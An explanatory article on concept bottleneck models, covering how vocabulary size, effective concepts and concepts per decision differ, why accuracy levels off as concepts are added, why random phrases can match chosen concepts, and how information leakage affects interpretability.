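# How many concepts should a concept bottleneck model use? Sparsity, accuracy and robustness to distribution shift

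## What is a concept bottleneck, and which numbers describe its size?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that makes a prediction in two steps. It first scores an input on a fixed list of concepts with names that people understand, such as "curved beak" or "bone spur". It then predicts the label from those scores alone. The list is called a bottleneck because all the information used in the prediction must pass through it. A person can read the scores, see which of them produced the prediction, and overwrite any that are wrong. An ordinary deep network doesn't allow this because it computes the label from pixels through layers of unnamed numbers.

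In 2009, before the design had its current name, researchers were recognising faces and animals from hand-labelled attributes. End-to-end networks, which learn the whole path from input to label, soon beat these systems on accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived and named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, and showed that it could lose little or no accuracy. They took their concepts from annotated datasets. Designers can now have a language model generate thousands of candidate concepts, so they have to decide how many to keep. The question of how many concepts a model should use is ambiguous, because a model can have a very long list of concepts and still need only two of them to recognise a given bird.

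### From photograph to label

Suppose a model must name the species in a photograph of a northern cardinal, a red songbird with a crest and a thick beak. A pretrained network, called the backbone, first turns the photograph into an embedding z, a vector of d numbers, where d is commonly between 500 and a few thousand. The embedding holds much information about the photograph, but its individual entries have no names.

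The concept layer then turns z into K concept scores, one for each concept on the list. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) writes the usual linear version as g(z) = W_c z, where W_c is a table of numbers with K rows and d columns. Each row holds the weights for computing one score, such as the score for "red plumage", from the embedding.

The last part is the head, which turns concept scores into a label. Any model can serve as the head, but *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers, found that linear models are by far the most popular choice. For every class, a linear head multiplies each concept score by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant. The model predicts the class with the highest total. If "red plumage" has a score of 0.9 and its weight for "cardinal" is 3, the concept contributes 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to the total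 for "cardinal". A CBM's explanation of a prediction is a list of the largest contributions.

Only the second half of the model is transparent. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that the step from image to concept scores remains a black box, so an explanation is only as reliable as the scores behind it. Still, a person can intervene by correcting those scores. Koh and colleagues simulated this with knee x-rays, where the label is a four-level grade of arthritis severity. Replacing two predicted concept values with radiologists' readings cut the root-mean-square error from above 0.4 grades to about 0.3.

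### Where the scores come from

A model can learn concept scores from human labels. Koh and colleagues used training data with both concept labels and final labels, and trained the concept layer to predict each concept. They compared three training schemes. In independent training, the head learns from the true concept labels and receives predicted scores only at test time. Sequential training fits the concept predictor first, then trains the head on its output. Joint training fits both at once, with a parameter λ that sets how much concept errors count relative to errors in predicting the final label. Under joint training, the scores may differ somewhat from the human labels if that improves the final prediction.

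The choice of concepts depends partly on the cost and quality of annotation. For birds, Koh and colleagues used Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, each marked for 312 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Every mark came from a single crowdworker with no expertise in birds, and one might call a belly red where another chose rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore assigned attributes to each species by majority vote across its photographs, then dropped any attribute that fewer than ten species had. This left the 112 concepts that researchers now commonly use. They also cut the clinical concepts in their knee data from 18 to 10, because the other eight were too rare for the model to learn accurately and keeping them made its arthritis grades less accurate.

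The other source is a vision-language model such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce vectors in the same space, where an image and a fitting text point in similar directions. To score a photograph for "red plumage", the designer embeds the photograph as x and the phrase as t, and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

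score = cos(x, t) = (x · t) / (‖x‖ ‖t‖)

Nobody has to label any concepts. The usual set-up, described in *AdaCBM* (2024), freezes both encoders and trains only the head's weights and constants. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) extended the method to backbones other than CLIP. They asked the language model GPT-3 for the features that help identify each class, filtered the answers, and computed a CLIP score for each training image with each remaining phrase. They then trained a concept layer on their chosen backbone to reproduce the pattern of those scores.

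A CLIP score measures how well a phrase matches an image, so it can be high even when the image doesn't show what the phrase describes. In *CHOQOLATE*, Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026) give the example of cats, where the score for "tail" moves with the scores for "hair" and "muzzle" and is high even for photographs that show only the face. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats high scores for absent concepts as hallucinations, and measures how often images without a concept score higher than images with it. Scores can also contain information about the label that the concepts' names don't account for, which is called information leakage.

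### Three ways to count

The vocabulary size K is the total number of concepts in the bottleneck. It is the same for every class and every input.

Srivastava and colleagues introduced a second count, the number of effective concepts (NEC), which depends on the weights in the head:

NEC = (number of nonzero weights in the head) / (number of classes)

A weight of zero means that the concept contributes nothing to the total for that class, so NEC is the average number of concepts that contribute to a class's total. In a dense head, where no weight is zero, NEC equals K. Designers lower NEC by adding a penalty on the size of the weights during training, which drives many of them to exactly zero.

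Concepts per decision is the number of concepts that materially contribute to one prediction. De Santis and colleagues measure this with the number of contributing concepts (NCC). For each image and class, they rank the concepts by the absolute size of their contributions and count how many of the top concepts it takes to reach a chosen share of the total, 95% in their experiments. NCC is the average of that count over images and classes.

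A toy model with six concepts and three classes shows how much the counts can differ. The table gives the weights of the model's head and the scores for one photograph of a cardinal whose crest lies flat. All constants are zero.

| Concept | Score | Weight for cardinal | Weight for blue jay | Weight for crow | Contribution to cardinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red plumage | 0.9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
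| Blue plumage | 0.0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Black plumage | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Raised crest | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.1 |
| Thick conical beak | 0.9 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| White wing bars | 0.0 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Here K is 6. The head has four nonzero weights for the cardinal, three for the blue jay and two for the crow, so NEC is 9/3 = 3. The totals are 4.6 for cardinal and 0.1 for each of the other two, so the model predicts "cardinal". Red plumage and the beak contribute 4.5 of the 4.6, or 98%, so the count for "cardinal" is two concepts. (Averaging the count over all three classes, as De Santis and colleagues do by default, gives 5/3.) If the same bird raises its crest and the crest score rises to 0.9, the two leading concepts contribute only 83% of the new total of 5.4, and the count for "cardinal" rises to three, while K and NEC stay the same.

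The table simplifies how CBMs score absent concepts. Many CBMs rescale their scores so that the average is zero, which gives an absent concept a negative score. The absent concept can then contribute considerably to a decision, and it appears in the explanation as, for example, "NOT raised crest".

Real models show the same spread on a larger scale. Oikarinen and colleagues used 128 concepts for a dataset with ten classes and 4,505 for one with a thousand, because each class adds candidate concepts, but they kept the number of nonzero weights per class between 25 and 35 in both. K also varies between models trained on the same dataset. For the 200 species of CUB, Koh and colleagues used 112 concepts, Oikarinen and colleagues 211, Kazmierczak and colleagues 226, and De Santis and colleagues 278.

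Confusing K with NEC can lead to a much less accurate model. A model can reach an NEC of 5 by keeping five concepts in total and connecting every class to all of them, or by keeping a large vocabulary and connecting each class to about five of its concepts. Srivastava and colleagues tested an example of each on the thousand classes of ImageNet. The method with five concepts in total classified 3.77% of the images correctly, while their own method, with a large vocabulary and a sparse head, classified 59.74% correctly. The two methods also differ in other ways, but five scores are very few for distinguishing a thousand classes.

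NEC also has a weakness when there are few classes. De Santis and colleagues note that with three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 nonzero weights, and therefore at most 15 concepts in use. A single class may need more than its share of these. They give the example of a pineapple, which looks quite different when peeled than when growing in a field. A model may need many concepts to recognize pineapples in all their forms, but only a few for any one picture. A limit on concepts per decision allows this. A designer can set a concept budget using any of the three counts, so it must be clear which one the budget limits.

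### What a designer wants from the number

Koh and colleagues set the benchmark for accuracy by comparing CBMs with standard networks trained on the same data. On the knee x-rays, with 10 concepts, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The error was 0.418 grades with joint or sequential training, compared with 0.441 for the standard network. On CUB, with 112 concepts, the standard network misclassified 17.5% of the test photographs and the joint CBM 19.9%. They called this comparable, which is fair for the joint model. The sequential and independent versions, whose concept predictors are trained without regard to the final task, had error rates of about 24%.

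Designers also want explanations short enough to check. Srivastava and colleagues chose an NEC of 5 as their main test so that users could easily look over every concept behind a decision. That number is a judgement about how many concepts people are willing to check, and others have allowed more. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) keeps NEC near 30 in its comparisons. Knab and colleagues ask for a concept set that is sufficient for the task and still small enough to inspect. These two requirements conflict, because leaving out a concept may also leave out information that the label depends on.

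Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the model's accuracy under such a shift. Koh and colleagues built a drastic example, TravelingBirds, by cutting the CUB birds out of their photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Each species had one kind of background in training and a different one in testing, so a species always shown on a forest path might then appear in a coffee shop. The joint CBM had an error rate of 48.2% on this test, compared with 62.7% for the standard network, although it was slightly less accurate than the standard network on ordinary CUB.

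Their explanation is that many species share a concept such as "black wing", so the concept appears against many backgrounds in training and is less tied to any one of them. They did not expect every set of concepts to have this benefit, and warned that robustness depends on which concepts the designer picks and on what changes in the data. They also did not vary the number of concepts in this experiment, so it shows that a bottleneck can help but not whether a narrower one would help more.

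Besides CUB, four image datasets recur in work on these questions:

- CIFAR-10 has small photographs in ten everyday classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, 50,000 of them for training.
- ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes of objects and animals.
- MetaShift sorts everyday photographs by context, so that researchers can train on dogs in some surroundings and test on dogs in others.
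- RIVAL-10 takes some 26,000 photographs from ImageNet, in ten classes that match those of CIFAR-10, and adds labels for 18 attributes such as "wings" and "wheels".

### Growth since 2020

The survey by Knab and colleagues includes two papers from 2020 and fifty from 2025. More than 80% of the surveyed papers work on images only. The biggest change has been in where the concepts come from. Early models depended on human annotation, while newer ones increasingly use CLIP to score the concepts and language models to list them. The largest vocabularies are now far larger than an annotator could have compiled. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model of eight billion parameters built around more than 33,000 labelled concepts and a much larger number of unlabelled ones. The model also passes on a residual, the part of the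 network's internal state that none of the concepts captures, so it is not a strict bottleneck. Knab and colleagues observe that many papers still report results without taking the size of the concept set into account, which favours larger sets.

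## Why does accuracy level off as concepts are added?

Larger vocabularies usually give higher accuracy, but each added concept tends to contribute less than the ones before it. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, measured this on CUB, a dataset of bird photographs. They prompted GPT-3 for features that distinguish each species, searched those features for a good subset of a given size, and trained a linear head on CLIP's scores for that subset.

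| Vocabulary size (K) | Accuracy on CUB | Points gained per added concept |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31.67% | 3.9 |
| 16 | 48.55% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 60.27% | 0.7 |
| 312 | 65.17% | 0.02 |

The gain from the first eight concepts is measured from 0.5%, the accuracy of random guessing among 200 species. Increasing the number of concepts almost tenfold, from 32 to 312, raises accuracy by 4.9 percentage points.

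In a separate comparison with an earlier method, Yan and colleagues' model reached 63.88% accuracy with 200 concepts and 64.05% with 400, so doubling the number of concepts added 0.17 points. These figures don't belong on the same curve as those from the other comparison, where 312 concepts did better than 400 did here.

*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) introduced the earlier method, LaBo, which gives every class an equal share of the vocabulary. Yang and colleagues varied that share and averaged accuracy over eleven datasets, ranging from birds and food to satellite images and skin lesions. Average accuracy was 78.95% with one concept per class, 83.83% with five, 84.66% with ten, 85.26% with 25 and 85.71% with 50. "Per class" here means K divided by the number of classes, which differs from NEC because LaBo's head gives every concept a weight for every class.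 On CUB, 50 concepts per class makes a vocabulary of 10,000. These results use all the training images. The curve is steeper when images are few, which a later section explains.

Accuracy is sometimes still rising when all the available concepts are in use. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) scored photographs and class names on the same concepts and predicted the class whose scores best matched the photograph's. They ranked the concepts by importance and retrained the model on shorter lists. On ImageNet, accuracy was 69.33% with 500 concepts, 77.54% with 1,000, 80.38% with 2,000 and 81.74% with all 4,751. On CUB, it was 38.62% with 50 concepts, 60.16% with 200, 70.74% with 300 and 76.46% with all 370, so the last 70 concepts still added 5.7 points.

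Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the finer distinctions that bird species require. The training labels probably matter too. An object detector checked each photograph only for the concepts listed for its species, so a photograph had no positive concept if the shortened list omitted all of them. The share of CUB photographs with a positive concept was 44.8% with 50 concepts and 88.6% with 300.

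Where accuracy levels off also depends on what counts as one unit of the bottleneck. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) found that accuracy averaged over CIFAR-10, CUB and CIFAR-100 nearly stopped rising at 300 concepts. Kazmierczak and colleagues found that accuracy on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, plateaued at eight nodes, but each node combines several concepts.

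### A linear probe with fewer directions

Many CBMs compute their concept scores as linear functions of the embedding and then apply a linear head. In the notation of the previous section, the scores are W_c z. If W_f holds the head's weights and b its constants, the class totals are

totals = W_f (W_c z) + b = (W_f W_c) z + b

The two steps therefore amount to a single linear classifier on the embedding z. The usual baseline for CBMs is a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained directly on the embedding, without concepts. The probe can give each class any d weights, whereas the CBM's d weights for a class must be a weighted sum of the K rows of W_c, which are the concept directions. These sums form the span of the concept directions, so the CBM is a linear probe whose class weights are confined to that span.

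No head can therefore fit the data better than the best full probe, because the probe could use the same combined weights. Adding a concept cannot make the best possible fit worse, because the head can give it a weight of zero. Once the vocabulary contains d independent directions, it spans the whole embedding space, so the CBM can do everything the probe can and further concepts do not improve the best fit. The same is true of CLIP's cosine scores, since they are linear in the embedding once it has been scaled to length one. The argument does not depend on the names of the concepts, and the next section shows that even random words can work.

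Published results mostly fit this picture. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the linear probe averaged 87.38% accuracy, against 85.71% for LaBo with 50 concepts per class. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, took concept directions from a trained network's own embeddings. The original network's last layer is a linear classifier on the embedding, so the network's accuracy serves as the linear-probe baseline. On ImageNet, their most accurate version reached 79.60% with 3,000 concepts, against 80.9% for the original network. On CUB, it reached 74.64% with 200 concepts, against 76.7%.

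The bound applies to the best possible probe, but a probe fitted to a limited set of images may be less accurate. In the comparison by Gong and colleagues, LaBo scored 83.97% on ImageNet and the linear probe scored 83.90%, even though LaBo's scores are linear in the embedding. Restricting the weights can slightly improve accuracy on new images, even though it can't improve the best possible fit.

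A large vocabulary doesn't guarantee that a CBM will match the probe either. On CUB, LaBo has far more concepts than the embedding has entries, yet it scored 81.90% against the probe's 84.54%. This is probably because LaBo forces all the head's weights to be positive, so the head can't subtract one concept from another and can't represent much of the span.

### How much one more concept can add

The span argument gives a ceiling, but it doesn't explain why most of the rise comes early. To see why, we can treat the class totals of an unrestricted classifier as a target that the concepts must reproduce. Misspecification is the part of the target that the concepts can't express. A new concept helps only to the extent that it reduces misspecification.

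Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, track this quantity while they build a vocabulary. They fit the current concept scores to the target Y by least squares and call the part left over R, the residual. The share of the target covered so far is the explained variance:

EV = 1 − var(R) / var(Y)

As the vocabulary grows, EV approaches an upper limit set by the pool of candidate concepts. The pool comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that splits embeddings into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

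If an embedding has three uncorrelated entries with equal variance, and the target is 4z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃, the target's variance is proportional to 16 + 4 + 1 = 21. A concept that measures z₁ accounts for 16/21 of that variance, or 76%. A concept for z₂ adds 19%, and one for z₃ adds the last 5%. A fourth concept that measures z₁ + z₂ adds nothing, because the head can already compute that sum from the first two scores.

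With hundreds of entries the curve is smoother. Suppose that every ten concepts cover half of whatever the earlier ones left uncovered. The uncovered share after K concepts is then

u(K) = 2^(−K/10)

The unexplained share of the target is 50% after ten concepts, 25% after 20, 12.5% after 30, 3.1% after 50 and 0.1% after 100. The first ten concepts explain half of the target, while the fifth ten explain about 3%. The later concepts may be just as clear and visible in the photographs, but little is left for them to explain.

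Yan and colleagues' first curve looks much like this. If the ceiling is 65.17%, accuracy is 33.5 points below it with 8 concepts, 16.6 with 16 and 4.9 with 32. A gap that halved every eight concepts would be 33.5, 16.8 and 4.2 points. But three measurements and a ceiling taken from the same data can't establish a law, and LaBo's gap to the linear probe shrank much more slowly, from 3.55 points with five concepts per class to 1.67 with fifty.

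Accuracy can level off even before the concepts cover the whole target, because a prediction depends only on which class has the highest total. In the toy model of the previous section, "cardinal" had a total of 4.6 against 0.1, so a more exact total would not have changed the prediction.

The gains don't have to shrink from the start, however. Shi and colleagues also retrained their CUB model on randomly chosen concepts. Accuracy was 10.92% with 50 concepts, 24.25% with 100, 65.54% with 200 and 72.44% with 300. The second hundred concepts added 41 points, more than the first, and the third added only 7. Concepts can also be more useful together than separately. Wing length and body length may each help little in identifying a species whose birds vary in size, while the difference between them helps a lot. Gains shrink early when a selection method has put the most useful concepts first.

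### When the probe is not a ceiling

A concept bottleneck model can be more accurate than the linear probe if its concept scores are nonlinear functions of the embedding. Suppose an embedding has two entries, one for the colour of a bird's crown and one for the colour of its breast, each +1 for red and −1 for blue. One species always has a crown and breast of the same colour, and the other always has different colours. No weighted sum of the two entries separates these species. A concept scorer with a hidden layer can compute whether the crown and breast match, and a linear head can then separate the species using that score alone.

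Gong and colleagues compute nonlinear scores by approximating each image's embedding as a weighted sum of a few concept vectors and using the weights as scores. Their model beat the linear probe on ImageNet, by 84.48% to 83.90%, and on CUB, by 84.80% to 84.54%, but over eleven datasets it was 0.41 points less accurate on average. These small differences could also come from how each model was fitted. Shi and colleagues' model is also nonlinear, because it sets negative scores to zero and adds up only the five largest contributions, but its ImageNet accuracy still levels off as concepts are added. Nonlinear scoring can raise the accuracy at which the curve levels off, but it can't recover information that the embedding lacks.

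The argument also fails when training changes the backbone, and therefore the embedding, as in the joint training of Koh and colleagues. The fair comparison is then with a standard network trained from input to label. Joint training can also cause information leakage.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, estimated how much the named concepts alone could contribute. They trained several kinds of classifier using only the human concept labels for each photograph. The best identified the species 37.5% of the time, compared with reported accuracies of more than 70% for widely used CBMs. Because the labels are noisy, Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5% as the centre of a plausible range. Yan and colleagues had obtained 47.38% from a linear head on all 312 human-labelled attributes, also far below 70%.

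To find where the rest comes from, Saralajew and colleagues restricted the backbone to small patches of the image, so that a score for beak shape could no longer depend on the whole bird. The species accuracy that a classifier could recover from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. Training the concept scores on the species labels as well raised species accuracy again, but made the scores less accurate as descriptions of the concepts. A curve of accuracy against K for such a model measures how much label information K numbers can carry, which can be much more than a person could learn from the K named features in the photograph.

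### Overlap, the embedding and the scorer

Accuracy can level off because the concepts overlap, because the embedding lacks information, or because the scorer can't detect what the concepts name. Each cause has a different remedy.

Overlap is common because language models tend to describe the same feature in several ways. Shi and colleagues drop a candidate if its text embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with a concept they have already kept. This removes near-synonyms, but it misses a concept that duplicates a combination of several others, such as the z₁ + z₂ in the example above. Gong and colleagues exclude these too, by adding a concept only if its direction isn't a weighted sum of those already chosen. Even after filtering, much overlap can remain. When Shi and colleagues deleted 2,751 of the 4,751 concepts from their trained ImageNet model, without retraining it, accuracy went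 from 81.74% to 81.75%. The remedy is to add concepts of a different kind. Yan and colleagues pointed out that phrases they made by combining random colours with the word "wings" can hardly tell 200 species apart, however many there are. *Concepts in Motion* (2025), which applies CBMs to video, warns that a very large set of similar or irrelevant concepts may add noise as well as redundancy.

If the embedding limits accuracy, no list of concepts will raise it much. Yan and colleagues repeated their experiment with different versions of CLIP, using 32 concepts each time. Accuracy on CUB was 60.27% with the version used for their main results, 74.99% with a larger one and 82.60% with the largest. Switching from the first version to the largest added 22 points, while going from 32 to 312 concepts with the first version had added only 4.9. With 16 concepts, the largest version reached 73.28%,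 well above the first version's accuracy with 312.

A richer embedding explains only part of these gains. A stronger CLIP also matches phrases to images more accurately, which is the explanation Yan and colleagues give. A linear probe tests the embedding more cleanly because it uses no concepts. In Gong and colleagues' comparison, the probe misclassified 12.6% of images on average and their CBM misclassified 13.0%. A perfect set of linear concepts could close that small gap, but fixing most of the remaining errors would require a better embedding or a nonlinear model.

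The third cause is that a concept may distinguish the classes well in principle and still get a useless score. Some of the phrases that LaBo selected describe nothing visible, such as "named after the city of barberton" for a barberton daisy and "generally not painful" for a type of skin growth. Yang and colleagues showed annotators the ten images that CLIP had scored highest for a concept and asked them to mark the ones that the concept described. Across the eleven datasets, the annotators marked only 14.1% of the images on average, though some images were too small to judge easily. A phrase that describes nothing visible still adds a direction to the span and may even raise accuracy, but not by detecting what it names.

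Relations between objects are also hard to score. Shi and colleagues tested the object detector that labels their training images on 236 pairs of phrases, such as "dog jumping to catch a frisbee" and "dog resting beside a frisbee". The detector scored the correct phrase higher in 53.8% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance, compared with 82.6% for the multimodal model GPT-4o. When such a detector provides the labels, a concept about jumping dogs adds little to concepts for dogs and frisbees.

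With better concept scores, a model can therefore reach the same accuracy using fewer concepts. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a scoring method that needed 20 active concepts to match the accuracy its CLIP baseline reached with about 70. Both figures are NEC, not vocabulary size.

### Why Boolean rules get worse

An extra concept may not help a linear head, but it doesn't worsen the best possible fit. Other heads behave differently. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026) compared linear heads with heads built from Boolean rules in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*. A Boolean rule predicts a class only if all its conditions hold, for example "red plumage AND thick beak AND NOT blue plumage". They used CUB and CIFAR-10, each with more than 100 concepts. For each dataset, they drew random subsets of the concepts, from small to large, and trained every model from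 scratch on each subset.

The linear heads became more accurate as K grew, while the Boolean heads became less accurate. With the full vocabularies, the Boolean heads misclassified nearly 100% of test images in both datasets. On CIFAR-10 that is worse than guessing, which would be wrong 90% of the time. Presumably most images satisfied no rule. The same kinds of head did well on smaller concept sets, including a reduced version of CUB.

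De Santis and colleagues explain the decline by the way the rules combine concepts, since a single wrong concept breaks the whole rule. Suppose that the scorer gets each concept right 95% of the time, and that its errors are independent. The chance that all the concepts in a rule are right is then 0.95 multiplied by itself once for each concept:

- With 10 concepts, it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.
- With 50 concepts, it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.
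- With the 112 concepts commonly used for CUB, it is 0.95¹¹², or about 0.3%.

To keep the chance at 60% with 112 concepts, the scorer would have to get each one right about 99.5% of the time.

A linear head tolerates the same errors much better. Suppose it counts how many of 50 concepts match the description of each species, and a rival species differs from the correct one in 20 of them. The correct species fails to outscore the rival only if the scorer gets at least ten of those 20 wrong. At an error rate of 5%, the chance is about one in ninety million. Rivals that differ from the correct species in only two or three concepts are much easier to confuse with it, and extra concepts help by adding differences.

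Real errors are seldom independent. If a branch hides half the bird, many scores go wrong at once, while in a clear photograph nearly all may be right. The concepts in a long rule are therefore all scored correctly more often than the calculation predicts. The Boolean heads may also have done worse because they were trained independently, on the true concept labels, and so could not learn which concepts the scorer often gets wrong. Errors accumulate with the number of concepts in a rule, so a large K does harm when it makes the rules longer. But Boolean rules can leave concepts out, so a model could have a large vocabulary and still use short rules.

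## Why can random words match carefully chosen concepts?

A long enough list of meaningless phrases can give the same accuracy as a list of sensible ones. Yan and colleagues showed this on CUB by using phrases of one to five words, drawn at random from the whole English vocabulary, as the concepts in their usual set-up. With 512 random phrases, the model recognised bird species as well as a model with 512 features written by GPT-3. Its accuracy fell slightly with 256 random phrases and steeply with 64.

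The version of CLIP in this test represents an image with 512 numbers, so any 512 linearly independent directions are enough to match a linear probe, whether they come from phrases like "bright red crest" or from strings of unrelated nouns. Yan and colleagues suggest that random phrases work because their embeddings are nearly perpendicular to one another. Independent directions that are nearly parallel would also be enough in principle, but they give nearly identical scores, so the head has to rely on tiny differences between them.

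Their control experiment, which used phrases about randomly coloured wings, fits this account. These phrases have very similar embeddings, and they did worse than random phrases in long lists. They did better in short lists, where the meaning of the concepts matters most, presumably because wing colour at least has something to do with birds.

### How much K random directions recover

Srivastava and colleagues gave the observation a mathematical form. Write a linear probe's total for one class as f(z) = w · z + b, where the embedding z has d entries. Suppose the concept layer is a table of random numbers, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, so that each of the K "concepts" is a random direction. The best linear head on those K scores then approximates the probe's total with an expected squared error of

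E(K) ≤ λmax (1 − K/d) ‖w‖² if K < d, and E(K) = 0 if K ≥ d

Here λmax is the variance of the embeddings along the direction in which they vary most, and ‖w‖ is the length of the probe's weight vector. The expectation is over both the images and the random draw of directions.

The proof is short in the isotropic case, where the embeddings have the same variance σ² in every direction:

1. The head can give the class any combined weight vector v in the span of the K random directions.
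2. The head's constant can cancel any average difference from the probe. The remaining error is the variance of (w − v) · z, which is σ²‖w − v‖².
3. The best v is the point of the span nearest to w. The error is therefore σ² times the squared length of the part of w that lies outside the span.
4. Random normal directions favour no orientation, so the average is the same if the span is fixed as the first K coordinate axes and w points in a random direction. The d squared coordinates of w add up to ‖w‖², and by symmetry each averages ‖w‖²/d. The d − K coordinates outside the span therefore contribute (1 − K/d)‖w‖² on average.

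This gives E(K) = σ²(1 − K/d)‖w‖². If the variance differs between directions, it is at most λmax in any of them, which gives the general bound.

In the isotropic case the probe's total has variance σ²‖w‖², so 1 − K/d is the share of that variance that the random concepts miss. For d = 512 the shares are:

| Random concepts (K) | Share of the probe's variance missed | Correlation with the probe's total |
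|---|---|---|
| 64 | 87.5% | 0.35 |
| 256 | 50% | 0.71 |
| 512 | 0% | 1 |

The right species may have a wide enough lead to stay ahead even when half the variance is missing, which could explain why Yan and colleagues saw only a small loss with 256 phrases. Suppose that its lead over each rival is four times the standard deviation of the difference between their totals, and that the embeddings are normally distributed. With 256 random concepts, a given rival overtakes it about once in 30,000 photographs. With 64, that happens 6.5% of the time, so about 13 of 199 rivals would come out ahead.

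Real embeddings also vary much more in some directions than in others. If all the variation lay within 100 dimensions, 100 random concepts could reproduce the probe exactly, even with d = 512. The theorem is about how well a head can approximate one particular probe, but in practice the head is trained on the labels and may end up with different weights that classify just as well.

### Graded scores carry more than a yes or no

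When the concepts are random phrases, their names account for almost none of the label information in the scores, so nearly all the accuracy comes from information leakage. Sensible concepts can leak too, because a model usually passes on a graded score for each concept rather than a yes or no.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits. The task was to say whether a digit is odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so the true answer to both concepts was always no. A head that received the true answers could only guess, but one that received the predicted probabilities was right 69% of the time.

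A concept's score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no. A nine may look more like a four than a zero does, so the score for "is a four" can help tell nines from zeros even when it means "no" for both. In this dataset, that score roughly followed the direction in which the images varied most, and a classifier that used only that direction could tell odd digits from even ones with 86% accuracy.

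Mahinpei and colleagues had trained the concept scores first and the head afterwards, so the scores were never adjusted to help tell odd from even. Their result contradicts the common assumption that sequential training prevents leakage. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), for example, calls it a "zero-leakage protocol" and reports 72.09% accuracy on CUB with 16 concepts trained this way. Sequential training stops the label from shaping the scores, but the head can still use any other information the scores contain.

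Joint training rewards the model for adding more information to its concept scores. Mahinpei and colleagues also built a task with three independent yes-or-no facts, in which the label was "yes" if at least two were true. A head given the true values of only two facts can be right at most 75% of the time. The two facts agree half the time, which determines the label, and otherwise the head has to guess. A jointly trained model with the same two concepts exceeded 90% accuracy because its scores also carried information about the third fact.

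Rounding the scores to yes or no reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues defined concepts by random planes through the space of pixel values, and recorded only which side of each plane an image fell on. Even these yes-or-no answers became more useful for telling odd digits from even as the number of planes grew. The graded scores gave higher accuracy, which approached the 99% of a network trained directly on the pixels.

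The usual CUB training labels create a further problem because they are the same for every photograph of a species, including photographs that don't show some of the labelled parts. Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A scorer that used only what is visible would therefore match the training labels at about that rate, but the joint CBM in their tests matched 94.8%. To do this, it must recognise the species and fill in the concepts that usually go with it. Rounding the scores hardly matters in that case, since a linear classifier recovered the species from the graded scores 69.0% of the time and from the rounded ones 68.5%.

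High accuracy with a large vocabulary therefore doesn't show whether a model classifies images by the concepts it names. GPT-3's features might describe the birds correctly and still give the same accuracy as random phrases. To find out, a designer needs a test in which meaningless concepts score poorly.

### Does a limit on NEC give such a test?

Srivastava and colleagues proposed limiting NEC, the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight per class. In the isotropic case, five random directions in 1,024 dimensions recover about 0.5% of the variance of a class total. The head can use the five that best suit each class, but even the best five out of 1,024 recover only about 5%. Five well-chosen named concepts should recover much more.

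They compared their own method, VLG-CBM, with the label-free CBM of Oikarinen and colleagues and with a random concept layer that they left untrained. Every head had an NEC of 5:

| Dataset | Backbone | Random layer | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP-RN50 | 67.55% | 84.05% | 88.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP-RN50 | 29.52% | 56.52% | 65.73% |
| ImageNet | CLIP-RN50 | 18.04% | 52.88% | 59.74% |
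| CUB | CLIP-RN50 | 25.37% | 31.35% | 60.38% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 41.49% | 60.30% | 73.15% |
| CUB | ResNet-18 trained on CUB | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |

With CLIP-RN50, a version of CLIP, the limit works much as intended. The random layer is 21 points behind VLG-CBM on CIFAR-10 and 35 points behind on CUB. It still does far better than guessing, which would be 10% accurate on CIFAR-10. One reason is that training the head uses the labels to select a good set of five directions for each class, and there are more than nine trillion ways to choose five directions from 1,024.

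The last row is the exception. On CUB with a ResNet-18 backbone, the random layer is 15 points more accurate than the label-free CBM and only 7 points less accurate than VLG-CBM. This is probably because CLIP was trained on images and captions of all kinds, whereas this ResNet-18 was trained to classify the 200 species in CUB. Training on species labels pulls photographs of the same species together in the embedding, so almost any direction carries some information about the species.

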